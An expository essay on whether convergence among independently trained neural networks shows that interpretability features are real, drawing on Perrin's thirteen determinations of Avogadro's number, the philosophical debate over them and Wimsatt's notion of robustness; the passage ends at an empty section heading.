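# Agreement among independent methods as evidence that neural network features are real

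## What a network feature is and what the convergence argument claims

An artificial neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how these networks work inside, often describe them in terms of features, which are properties they take the network to represent internally, such as "curve", "dog" or "Arabic text". Researchers can't observe features directly. They look for them by using several methods to find patterns in long lists of numbers, and any of those methods could produce a pattern that reflects the method more than the network.

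One proposed remedy is to compare networks that were trained separately. According to the convergence argument, if many of them come to represent the same things, those things are probably real and not artefacts. The physicist Jean Perrin argued similarly for the existence of atoms, noting that thirteen ways of counting them gave nearly the same number. Whether the convergence argument works depends first on what a feature is.

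### From an input to activations

A network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. In many image networks this function replaces any negative sum with zero, so that the neuron computes

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k + b)$$

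where the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is a constant. The output $a$ is the neuron's activation. A photograph enters the first layer as pixel values, each layer computes its activations from those of the last, and the final layer produces, for instance, a score for every label the network can assign.

The activations of one layer, written in order, form a vector, which is an arrow in a space with one axis for each neuron. The arrow that a network assigns to an input is its representation of that input. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) puts the number of neurons in a modern model's layer at many thousands. Nobody can picture a space with that many axes, but the directions of the arrows can still be compared. Similar inputs tend to get arrows that point in similar directions. In a language model, the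 arrow for "dog" lies near the one for "furry" and far from the one for "molasses".

Training sets a network's weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes into training: an architecture (the arrangement of layers), a dataset, a task that scores the network's performance, and a learning rule that adjusts the weights step by step from a random starting point. The seed is the number that fixes this starting point. If a researcher changes only the seed, training produces a network with different weights, but the two networks are still repeats of one procedure.

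Simon and his co-authors stress that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network. Disputes about features are therefore about which patterns in the activations should count as parts of the network, not about whether the activations exist.

### Neurons and directions

The curve detector is the standard example. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves in one orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations.

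They offered seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Images generated from scratch to increase a neuron's activation showed curves. The photographs that activated it most strongly contained curves in the expected orientation, as did the artificial drawings that activated it. When they rotated a photograph, the activation of one neuron fell and that of its neighbour in the family rose. The other three arguments came from the weights. The incoming weights implement a procedure for detecting curves. The later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to things like circles and spirals. A replacement with weights set by hand behaved much like the original. This is strong evidence about one network, but it doesn't show whether any other network has the same feature.

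Many neurons respond to things that have nothing obvious in common. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and his colleagues call such neurons polysemantic, and they traced one way they arise. One layer of the network contains a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition, and it presumably saves space. A layer of $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles, so it can hold many more features than neurons as long as few of them occur together.

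For this reason, researchers usually define a feature as a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is a special case. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, and the "car" direction weighted the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. If an input produced activations of 5 and 10, the car feature would have strength 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11.

Researchers have not fully settled on what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called features: neurons, directions, the entries in a sparse autoencoder's list, and the nodes of a circuit (a small subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines a feature functionally, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. The review does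 not commit to an exact mathematical form, and it treats existing methods as approximations shaped by their own assumptions.

A different ambiguity matters more for the convergence argument. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means a network component and sometimes the property of the input that the component represents. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property the content. The neuron in InceptionV1 is a vehicle, and the curve in the photograph is its content. Two networks share no neurons, so when researchers report that both have "the same feature", they mean that each contains a vehicle with the same content. A claim that the feature is real could be about the vehicle, the content or the link between them.

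### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

If features are directions and outnumber neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder instead has a wide middle layer, with many more neurons than the layer under study. Its training discourages it from using more than a few of these neurons at once. The rationale, according to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025), is that a dataset may span many concepts, while a single sentence or image usually contains very few.

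In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, the tool takes a vector of activations $h$ and computes a much longer list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations as

$$\hat{h} = b + Dz$$

where each column of the matrix $D$ is a direction and the matching entry of $z$ gives the amount of that direction to add. Training adjusts $D$, $b$ and the rule for computing $z$ so as to minimise the average of

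$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes nonzero coefficients, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. After training, each column of $D$ is a candidate feature. A person or another model proposes a label for it based on the inputs where its coefficient is large. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that brought the method to language models, found these directions easier to interpret than those from comparable methods.

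This objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from few directions. Lamsiyah and her co-authors treat the recovery of underlying structure as a separate question. Researchers can check recovery only when they already know the underlying structure. The survey reports one such experiment, with artificial data built from 128 known features. A common type of sparse autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 directions per input, and 23.4% when it could use 50.

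A list of features can also be too long. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, imagines a network that represents coloured shapes by combining three colours with three shapes. Six directions, one for each colour and shape, describe it correctly. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity could learn nine, one for each combination, and would then list "red triangle" as a separate feature.

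### Realism and instrumentalism

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how to understand claims about things nobody can see unaided. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a virus is causing the fever. A realist takes this literally and holds that the patient's body contains particles of a certain kind, that they would be there even if nobody had thought of viruses, and that medicine has found out something about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* identifies the three general commitments behind this reading: the world exists independently of minds, scientific statements about it are literally true or false, and the best theories amount to knowledge of it. An instrumentalist treats talk of the virus as a device for predicting who will fall ill next and when the fever will pass. *What is Scientific Realism?* describes talk of theoretical entities,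 on this view, as no more than "useful fiction" or a "convenient shorthand".

Few people today are instrumentalists about viruses, but instrumentalism about features still has supporters. Realists hold that features exist, in the network or in the world, independently of the method that finds them. On this view, a sparse autoencoder that yields a "red triangle" feature for the network above has got the features wrong, even if its reconstruction is excellent. Instrumentalists hold that a list of features is a way of describing a network, and that it is good to the extent that it helps people predict and change what the network does. Two quite different lists could then both be good, for different purposes.

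Williams and colleagues lean towards instrumentalism. They reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, whether or not it matches the network's "real" structure. The DeepMind researcher, who works on sparse autoencoders, separates a weak claim from a strong one. There is good evidence for the weak claim, that networks represent some simple properties as directions. The strong claim, that the whole computation consists of such directions, each with a single meaning a person could grasp in isolation, is much more speculative. It depends on the world already being divided into simple properties, and it is hard to say even whether "dog" is one property or a compound of breeds, or whether "greyhound" is simpler.

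An instrumentalist can accept all seven arguments about curve detectors without accepting that the features are real, since the arguments show that "curve detector" is an excellent description of certain neurons in InceptionV1. Agreement among networks seems to offer a way past this disagreement, because if a description merely happened to suit one network, there would be no particular reason to expect it to suit another network with different weights equally well.

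Earlier work on superposition tentatively defined features as the properties of the input to which any sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Under that definition, nobody could discover that features are universal, because a property that failed to recur across networks would not count as a feature. For agreement to serve as evidence, researchers have to identify the features in each network before comparing them.

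### Where the universality claim came from

Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features. An early systematic test came from Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture and data, changing only the random seed. The four had nearly equal accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the researchers wanted to know whether they had reached it in the same way. They ran the same images through all four networks and recorded the activations. For each neuron in one network, they then looked for the neuron in another whose activations had the highest correlation with its own. Some neurons had nearly perfect matches and others had none, so the researchers concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only occasionally. They were interested partly because knowing which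 neurons correspond might make it possible to merge networks.

Five years later Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a general thesis of universality, that analogous features and circuits form "across models and tasks". They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks with different architectures, and had found a few such low-level features in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal and were wary of relying on correlation, because detectors of fur texture and dog bodies would be highly correlated but still be different features. They mainly wanted to know whether findings about one network carry over to the next. Researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features if universality held in its strongest form, but would have to study a few important networks one at a time if it was mostly false.

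The step from agreement to reality is most explicit in Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with different tasks, data and types of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". In their picture an underlying world, $Z$, gives rise both to images and to texts, and networks that learn from either one come to represent $Z$. They compare whole representations and not single features. For each network they compute how similar it makes every pair of inputs,

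$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector that the network assigns to input $x$ and the brackets stand for the inner product, which grows as two vectors point more nearly the same way. Then they check whether two networks give an input the same nearest neighbours. Two networks could pass this test without sharing a single neuron-sized feature.

Huh and his co-authors distinguish their Platonic hypothesis from a more modest one, that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. The Platonic hypothesis adds that this shared representation reflects the underlying reality. They relate it to convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories are getting closer to the truth. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".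 The evidence is in dispute, both for the claim that networks converge and for the claim that what they converge on reflects reality.

### The argument in numbered form

Laboratory scientists use the same reasoning. Small dense bodies in blood platelets show up under both light microscopes and electron microscopes, which work by very different physical processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both instruments revealed the same thing and that thing did not exist. The argument below replaces the microscopes with networks.

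1. Separately trained networks agree: they come to represent the same features.
2. This agreement would be a remarkable coincidence unless something common to the networks produced it.
3. The networks are independent of one another, so the agreement does not come from a fault or a habit that they share.
4. Therefore the common source is the feature itself, which is real.

The next sections test each premise and the step to the conclusion. Whether networks agree is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between single neurons, directions and whole representations. The claim about coincidence depends on how probable the agreement would be if the features were not real, and we cannot determine that probability from the agreement alone.

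The comparison with microscopes is weakest on independence. The four networks of Li and colleagues differed only in their random seed, so they are more like four photographs from one microscope than four microscopes. Even networks with different architectures often learn from the same images, and stronger networks might then agree because they have all learned the quirks of that dataset. The common source of the agreement could also be something other than the feature, such as the dataset, the learning rule or, where the features come from sparse autoencoders, the bias toward few directions that researchers built into the tool.

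## Perrin's thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number

The argument from agreement owes much of its reputation to one episode in physics. Between 1908 and 1913, Jean Perrin used three methods to measure the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance, and he compared his results with those other physicists had obtained by quite different methods. The numbers were close, and a century-long dispute about atoms soon ended. Philosophers still disagree about how the numbers supported the conclusion that atoms exist. Some think the agreement was not what mattered, and one prominent critic thinks it is a mistake to read the numbers as evidence for atoms.

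### The number and the doubts about atoms

Nineteenth-century chemists knew the relative weights of molecules but not their absolute weights. An oxygen molecule weighs 16 times as much as a hydrogen molecule, so 32 grams of oxygen contain as many molecules as 2 grams of hydrogen. Chemists called such an amount a gram-molecule (now a mole), and Avogadro's number, $N$, is the number of molecules in it. Today's value is 6.022 × 10²³, or 60.2 in the units of 10²² that Perrin and his contemporaries used. The figures below use the same units.

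Chemistry alone could not determine Avogadro's number. Perrin (1926) pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, that every chemical law would stay the same if all atoms became a thousand or a billion times smaller. The laws concern proportions, which would hold even if matter were continuous.

James Clerk Maxwell used the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as molecules in constant motion, to calculate from a gas's viscosity how far a molecule travels between collisions. Smaller molecules travel farther, so this distance and the volume of the same substance when solid together give the size and number of the molecules. The estimates of $N$ ranged from 40 to 120. Better instruments could not narrow the range much, because the calculation assumed, among other simplifications, that molecules are perfectly round.

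The theory also had a conspicuous failure. If molecules were smooth, hard and round, a gas should need about 1.67 times as much heat to warm by one degree at constant pressure as at constant volume, but experiments gave a ratio of 1.4. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, recounts that Maxwell thought in 1860 that this overturned the whole hypothesis. The discrepancy was still a main topic at a 1911 physics conference where Perrin presented his results.

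Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, traces Perrin's idea of using agreement among different phenomena as evidence to an article of 1901. Perrin conceded there that the kinetic theory deserved little credit for explaining facts that physicists had designed it to explain. But he thought that if unrelated phenomena led to similar values for the size and number of molecules, this would be the next best thing to seeing the molecules.

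### Grains that behave like molecules

Microscopic grains in water move constantly and irregularly. The botanist Robert Brown noticed this in 1827, and physicists named it Brownian movement after him. According to Coko, the French physicist Léon Gouy had shown by the end of the century that the movement did not depend on any outside influence anyone could think of. That left the agitation of the liquid's molecules as the most likely cause. Perrin treated each grain as a very large molecule. If the gas laws hold for both light and heavy molecules, they might also hold for much heavier grains visible under a microscope.

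His first experiment relied on the fact that air gets thinner with height. In oxygen at 0 °C the density halves with every 5 kilometres. Hydrogen, whose molecules are 16 times lighter, takes 80 kilometres. A cloud of grains in water should thin out in the same way, but over a distance that fits under a microscope:

$$\ln\frac{n_0}{n} = \frac{N\,w\,h}{R\,T}$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of grains in a small volume at one level, $n$ is the number in an equal volume at a height $h$ above it, $w$ is the weight of a grain minus the buoyant force of the water, $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. Every quantity in the equation except $N$ can be measured.

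The hard part was getting grains of equal size. Perrin dissolved gamboge, a plant resin, in alcohol and added water, which made the resin separate out as tiny spheres. He then sorted them in a centrifuge. After months of daily work, a kilogram of resin yielded a few tenths of a gram of grains about three-quarters of a micrometre across. He sealed a drop of the mixture in a chamber a tenth of a millimetre deep, photographed one thin layer after another and counted the grains.

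In Perrin's most careful series, the number of grains halved with every 6 micrometres of height. The density of oxygen halves over five kilometres, roughly 800 million times as far, so a grain weighed roughly 800 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. Perrin could therefore calculate the molecule's weight from the grain's, which gave 68 for $N$. He and his assistants varied the mass of the grains fiftyfold and changed the resin, the liquid and the temperature, and $N$ stayed the same within the margin of error.

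The second experiment measured how far grains move. Earlier experimenters had tried to measure their speed, but a grain changes direction too often for anyone to follow. Mayo (1996), in *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*, notes that the speeds they obtained implied energies 100,000 times too small. Albert Einstein's 1905 theory avoided this problem by using only the straight-line distance between a grain's positions at the start and end of an interval. Perrin and his collaborators marked these positions for many grains, often a minute apart. They varied the viscosity of the liquid by a factor of 125 and obtained values of $N$ between 55 and 72. The most careful measurements gave 69.

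Einstein also had a formula for the rotation of grains, but he did not expect anyone to test it, since a sphere one micrometre across turns about 8 degrees in a hundredth of a second. Larger spheres turn more slowly, so Perrin made some that were 13 micrometres across and tracked their rotation using small bubbles trapped inside them. Spheres of this size sink, and nearly everything he dissolved in the water to keep them afloat made them clump together, but urea did not. About 200 rough measurements of angles gave 65 × 10²² for Avogadro's number.

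### One determination worked through

Einstein's formula for displacement shows how much theory a single determination needs. In Perrin's account the reasoning starts from a column of grains like the one in the first experiment. Gravity pulls the grains down, and Brownian movement carries them from the crowded lower layers into the emptier upper ones. Once the column has settled, the two flows cancel. The gas laws give the size of the upward flow. Stokes' law, the formula for the drag on a sphere moving slowly through a liquid, gives the downward one. Setting them equal yields the rate at which grains spread,

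$$D = \frac{RT}{6\pi\eta r N}$$

where $\eta$ is the viscosity of the liquid and $r$ the radius of a grain. Along any one axis, the average of the squared displacement after a time $t$ is $2Dt$, so

$$\overline{x^2} = \frac{RTt}{3\pi\eta r N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N = \frac{RTt}{3\pi\eta r\,\overline{x^2}}$$

For example, grains of radius 0.5 micrometres in water at 293 K, where the viscosity is 0.001 pascal-seconds, might have a root-mean-square displacement of 5.1 micrometres along one axis after 30 seconds. The numerator is then 8.314 × 293 × 30, or about 73,100. The denominator is 3π × 0.001 × (0.5 × 10⁻⁶) × (5.1 × 10⁻⁶)², or about 1.23 × 10⁻¹⁹. Dividing gives $N$ ≈ 6.0 × 10²³, an estimate of the number of molecules in a mole from measurements made with a ruler, a clock, a thermometer and a microscope.

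They depend on several assumptions to do so. One is that a grain has the same average kinetic energy as a molecule, so that the gas laws apply to it. Another is that Stokes' law, which physicists had established for large spheres falling steadily, also holds for a tiny, jittering grain. The formula also assumes that only molecular agitation moves the grains, and that the liquid near a grain has the same viscosity as the liquid in bulk.

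Other methods share some of these assumptions. The height experiment also requires the first, and the two methods are closely related because Einstein's derivation begins with a settled column of grains. The rotation formula needs an extended version of the first assumption, in which a grain has as much rotational energy as translational energy. Coko lists Stokes' law among the assumptions of the height experiment, and physicists who measured the charge on tiny droplets used the law to infer the droplets' size.

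Avogadro's number can also be found by counting helium atoms, without relying on drag, viscosity or the energy of a grain. Radium gives off helium atoms at high speed, and each makes a flash on a suitable screen or a jerk in an electrical instrument. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted them and found that a gram of radium emits 34 billion per second. Other measurements showed that a gram of radium produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium gas in a year. Dividing the number of atoms emitted in a year by that volume, and multiplying by the 22.4 litres that a gram-molecule of gas occupies, gives 62 × 10²². The calculation assumes that every flash is one atom and that helium gas consists of single atoms.

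### The thirteen values

Perrin's book *Les Atomes* (1913) closes with a table that brings these results together with those of other physicists.

| Phenomenon | What physicists measured | $N$ (× 10²²) |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | Friction between layers of gas | 62 |
| Brownian movement: height | Number of grains at each level | 68.3 |
| Brownian movement: displacement | Distance moved in a set time | 68.8 |
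| Brownian movement: rotation | Angle turned in a set time | 65 |
| Brownian movement: diffusion | Rate at which grains spread | 69 |
| Critical opalescence | Light scattered by a fluid near its critical point | 75 |
| Blue of the sky | Light scattered by air | 60 (?) |
| Black-body spectrum | Radiation from a hot cavity | 64 |
| Charged spheres in a gas | Charge on microscopic particles | 68 |
| Radioactivity: charge | Charge carried by a counted number of particles | 62.5 |
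| Radioactivity: helium | Volume of gas from a counted number of atoms | 64 |
| Radioactivity: radium | Share of the radium lost in a given time | 71 |
| Radioactivity: energy | Heat released and speed of the particles | 60 |

The question mark is Perrin's. The values range from 60 to 75, so the highest is 25% higher than the lowest. In the older gas calculations, the highest was three times the lowest. Perrin concluded that the existence of molecules was now at least as certain as the principles of thermodynamics.

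The table contains fewer than thirteen independent methods. Four rows come from grains in liquids and share the assumption that grains behave like molecules. Four come from radioactivity and rely on the same counts of particles. Perrin described the reasoning behind the black-body value as similar to that of the kinetic theory. Even so, the table spans at least five unrelated kinds of phenomena, and no assumption about grains could affect the amount of helium that radium produces.

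### Whether the agreement did the work

Wesley Salmon and Nancy Cartwright both argue from the agreement among the results. In passages from the 1980s that Mayo quotes, Salmon argues that if there were no atoms, the experiments would have nothing to do with one another, and their matching results would be "an utterly astonishing coincidence". He explains the match by a common cause to which all the experiments are sensitive. Cartwright, who is more cautious about theory, thinks that any one of the thirteen phenomena would have been enough if physicists had been sure how atoms produced it. They were not sure, so each result might have been an artefact of the experiment. She argues that thirteen artefacts would hardly have yielded the same number, and that atoms are therefore the most probable cause.

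Mayo thinks this describes an argument that came later. According to her, Perrin's work on Brownian movement had to succeed before anyone could compare it with the blue of the sky, because otherwise he would have had no reliable value to compare. She says it succeeded through severe testing, meaning tests that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. If molecular impacts cause the movement, displacements along an axis must follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance of $2Dt$. Drifts and currents would upset that pattern. Perrin also observed that two grains move independently even when very close together, which rules out currents in the liquid. Mayo accepts that he often argued from coincidence, but says he did so mainly to check delicate measurements against one another.

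Peter Achinstein also treats the case as ordinary experimental evidence. In *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, Chen and Hricko reconstruct his argument in two steps, neither of which requires thirteen methods. First, experimenters eliminated other possible causes of Brownian movement, such as convection currents and vibrations from traffic, which left molecules as the likely cause. Second, Perrin's results were very probable if molecules exist and have the properties he attributed to them.

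Coko defends the agreement on historical grounds in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*. Nineteenth-century scientists had often linked Brownian movement to molecules because of its general character. These arguments made the molecular explanation the most plausible one available, but the match between numbers was crucial in convincing the scientific community. Coko also distinguishes two kinds of independence. Methods are independent in theory if they rest on different assumptions. They are independent in origin if the people using them did not know one another's results and so could not have adjusted their own to fit. Perrin said he was lucky that most of the other determinations were being made at the same time as his, by people who had not seen his figures.

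One later correction supports Mayo's view of how experimenters find errors. In the 1913 table, the height and displacement methods give 68.3 and 68.8, but this close match was partly accidental. Perrin had made his best displacement measurements on grains that started 6 micrometres from the bottom of the chamber. His student René Costantin then worked with much thinner preparations and found that a nearby wall slows the grains down. Measurements away from the walls gave 64. The agreement between the two methods had not revealed this error, which Costantin found by varying the conditions within a single method.

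Coko nevertheless has a good answer to the claim that Perrin could have stopped there. The height experiment relied on so many doubtful assumptions that no single result from it could have been enough to establish both the value of $N$ and the reliability of the method. Agreement with a method that uses different assumptions supports the value and the method together. The case for atoms needed both severe testing within each method and comparison between methods, which addressed different doubts.

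### Van Fraassen's objection

Van Fraassen accepts the numbers and their agreement, but he thinks Perrin achieved what he calls empirical grounding. He objects to the usual story, in which atoms were a hypothesis about invisible things until Perrin proved that they exist.

Van Fraassen's model is a much older dispute, in which followers of Descartes complained that Newton had brought mass and force into physics although nobody can measure them directly. Newtonians replied by showing how to measure them. For example, they could calculate the ratio of two weights' masses from their acceleration when hung over a pulley. But this measures mass only if Newton's laws apply to the pulley, so a Cartesian who rejects the laws has no reason to accept the result. Van Fraassen thinks science connects every theoretical quantity with observation in this way, and he does not consider it a defect.

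Van Fraassen draws two requirements from the mathematician Hermann Weyl. The first, which van Fraassen calls determinability, is that for every significant quantity in a theory, there must be conditions in which measurements, combined with the theory's own equations, fix its value. The second, concordance, is that all the ways of fixing the value must give the same answer. Van Fraassen adds a condition from Clark Glymour, that the same measurements could have had results that refuted the hypothesis, so that the theory's success isn't guaranteed.

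By this standard, the problem with nineteenth-century atomism was scientific rather than philosophical. In 1836, after his measurements of the density of mercury and sulphur vapour had failed to yield consistent atomic weights, the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas said he would like to erase the word "atom" from science. Atomism was not alone in relying on things nobody could observe, since some rival theories postulated new forms of energy that were also unobservable.

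Perrin's achievement, on this account, was to complete the grounding. Each of his determinations converts an instrument reading into a number of molecules, using equations that describe matter as made of molecules. If molecules did not exist, the calculation would not be a count of anything. Even the step from grains to molecules was an addition to the theory, and Perrin admitted that he could not assert it without hesitation. So the agreement shows that physicists can give the theory's quantities definite and consistent values, but it isn't independent evidence that the theory is true, because every determination already assumes the theory.

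Van Fraassen has two further arguments. First, the kinetic theory that Perrin used described molecules as hard elastic balls. Physicists had good reason to think that description wrong, so if the agreement proved the theory, it proved something false. Second, Perrin showed how to do without molecules. Setting two expressions for $N$ equal eliminates $N$, so thirteen expressions give twelve equations that relate only observable things, such as the glow of a furnace and the spreading of grains in water. Van Fraassen allows that the results can still be read as evidence for molecules, but he finds that reading strange. In his view, Perrin established that physics should keep modelling matter as atoms and not look for a rival approach.

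### Replies, and a narrower realism

Chen and Hricko summarise three realist accounts of the case. Alan Chalmers answers the point about false theories by dividing the kinetic theory into separate claims and asking which of them the experiments tested. He concludes that the theory as a whole was false but many of its claims were roughly correct, since otherwise such varied evidence would be very unlikely to fit its predictions.

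Stathis Psillos puts the case in terms of probability. Let $p$ be the probability of the atomic hypothesis before the experiments. Let $f$ be the probability of the observed value of $N$ if the hypothesis is false, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is true. The probability afterwards is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If $p$ is 0.2 and $f$ is 0.01, this is about 0.96. Psillos argues that $f$ was very small, and that $p$ was not very low because experimenters had already excluded other explanations of Brownian movement.

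Robert Hudson is a realist about atoms but considers arguments from agreement uninformative at best. He thinks Perrin regarded the height experiment as his most reliable method and used it to calibrate the others, much as one checks a new thermometer against a trusted one. In his view, we are justified in believing in atoms because the experiments confirmed successive additions to the atomic picture, while the theory of continuous matter had no comparable success.

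Psillos's reply addresses the disagreement most directly and shows why it persists. Van Fraassen agrees that the results could have conflicted, and that their agreement therefore depended on nature. A realist then asks why the results agreed. If there were no atoms, nobody would have had reason to expect a furnace and a suspension of resin to yield the same number. Van Fraassen does not think that science must explain every such success. He also has reason to ask where $f$ comes from, since "there are no atoms" predicts nothing in particular. Lin (2024), in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, traces part of the stalemate to this point. Achinstein and Psillos assume that evidence gives a hypothesis an objective probability, while van Fraassen belongs to a tradition that has long resisted the idea.

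He is right that every determination presupposes the theory, but this is less damaging than it first appears. He uses "kinetic theory" for the whole body of work from early chemical atomism to statistical mechanics, and the thirteen methods draw on different parts of it. The viscosity calculation assumes that molecules are hard and round, while the helium count assumes only that they are discrete. A false assumption about shape could distort the first result but would not affect the second, so it can't explain why the two agree. The methods all share little more than the assumption that matter comes in separate units, with a definite number to the gram-molecule.

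Chen and Hricko propose that if experimenters can determine how many discrete things of some kind there are in a given quantity, that is a strong reason to believe in them. Nobody ever determined how many particles of phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, were in a gram of anything. By this criterion, Perrin established that unobservable, discrete particles exist and that a gram-molecule of any substance contains the same number of them. Chen and Hricko defend realism about these two claims only. Perrin did not establish the kinetic theory or Einstein's model of Brownian movement, which he used to make the count. Nor did he show that all atoms of an element are identical and indivisible, which is false.

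Chen and Hricko reconstruct Perrin's case from his three experiments on grains, even though the count there depends heavily on equations they decline to believe. The helium determination suits their position better, because physicists counted those events one at a time. Chen and Hricko also suspend judgement on whether several independent methods strengthen the kinetic theory. But the agreement between the grain and helium results is what gives an outsider some reason to trust the equations for grains, at least as instruments.

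### What made the case strong

All thirteen methods measured the same quantity in the same unit, so any reader of the table could judge how well the results agreed and see that 75 fits less well than 64. Agreement is much harder to grade when the claim is only that both methods find something there. Two neural networks that both contain curve detectors share a kind of feature, but researchers still have to decide how similar the detectors must be to count as the same.

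The results could also easily have disagreed. Coko reports that Perrin considered any value from zero to infinity possible when he began the height experiment. In early tests of Einstein's formula, The Svedberg in Sweden, Max Seddig in Germany and Victor Henri in France all failed to confirm it, and Henri concluded in 1908 that it did not apply to the grains he had studied. Some French physicists took this as a sign that electrical forces helped to move the grains. Perrin at first suspected a mistake in Einstein's reasoning. He changed his mind when about 3,000 measurements, on grains whose radius he knew exactly, gave 70.5, the same value he then had from the height experiment.

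That episode also shows that the results were not fully independent. The other laboratories worked without knowledge of Perrin's figures, but Perrin knew the result of the height experiment when he and his students measured displacements. The two experiments also used the same grains, so an error in the radius would have pushed both values in the same direction. It would have affected the height value more, because $N$ varies inversely with the radius in the displacement formula but inversely with the radius cubed in the height formula, which uses the weight of a grain and therefore its volume. If Perrin had underestimated the radius by 3 per cent, the displacement value would have been about 3 per cent too high and the height value nearly 10 per cent too high. Varied sources of error are useful because a mistake that affects two methods differently tends to show up as a discrepancy.

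Compared with today's value of $N$, eleven of the thirteen values are too high and the other two are almost exactly right. The average of all thirteen is 66, about 10 per cent too high. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, so many high values would turn up in only about one in 90 such tables. Some of the methods probably shared a bias, but we can't tell which from the table alone. However, a shared bias of 10 per cent can't explain why the results differed by only a quarter, when they could have differed by factors of thousands if the methods had not been measuring a common quantity.

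## Wimsatt's robustness as a test of what is real

Perrin could compare his methods because each estimated the same number. Most claims about what exists don't involve such a number, but scientists still have to decide whether a cell structure, a personality trait or a social group is real or a product of how they looked for it. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt proposed a general test for such cases. He called a thing robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it.

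### The procedure

Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, reprint Wimsatt's paper and treat it as the starting point for later work on the subject. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring the thing.
2. Look for what is the same in their results.
3. Find out how far the sameness extends and what conditions it depends on.
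4. Explain the cases where it breaks down.

An ordinary table passes the test easily. Sight, touch and the sound of knocking all put its edges in roughly the same place, and very few illusions could fool every sense in the same way. Dreams and drug-induced hallucinations can involve several senses, but they don't stay consistent over time or between observers. Wimsatt thinks similar reasoning lay behind the view of seventeenth-century philosophers that shape, which people can see and feel, belongs to objects themselves, while colour, which they can only see, is subjective.

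The last two steps matter because a real thing can fail to show up. Scientists combined many spacecraft images of Mars to get clear pictures. Random noise averaged out, while anything that stayed in one place became clearer. Mars's moon Deimos was never in the same place twice, so this process removed it along with the noise. The scientists knew that Deimos was there and adjusted the program to find it.

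Wimsatt applied the procedure to many kinds of cases. Two different experiments may produce the same phenomenon, several psychological tests may rank people in the same order, or different models may lead to the same theorem. A large-scale property may also stay the same while the small-scale details change, as the temperature of a gas does while its molecules move.

Wimsatt bases his trust in robust things on the mathematics of reliability. If an argument has $m$ steps, and each has a probability $p$ of containing a mistake, the probability that the whole argument has no mistakes is $(1-p)^m$. With ten steps and $p = 0.1$, this is only 0.35. By contrast, if $m$ independent methods each have a probability $p$ of going wrong, the probability that they all go wrong is $p^m$, which is 0.001 for three methods with $p = 0.1$. This formula does not hold for methods that share a fault, because they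 can all go wrong together.

### Measurements, models and changed conditions

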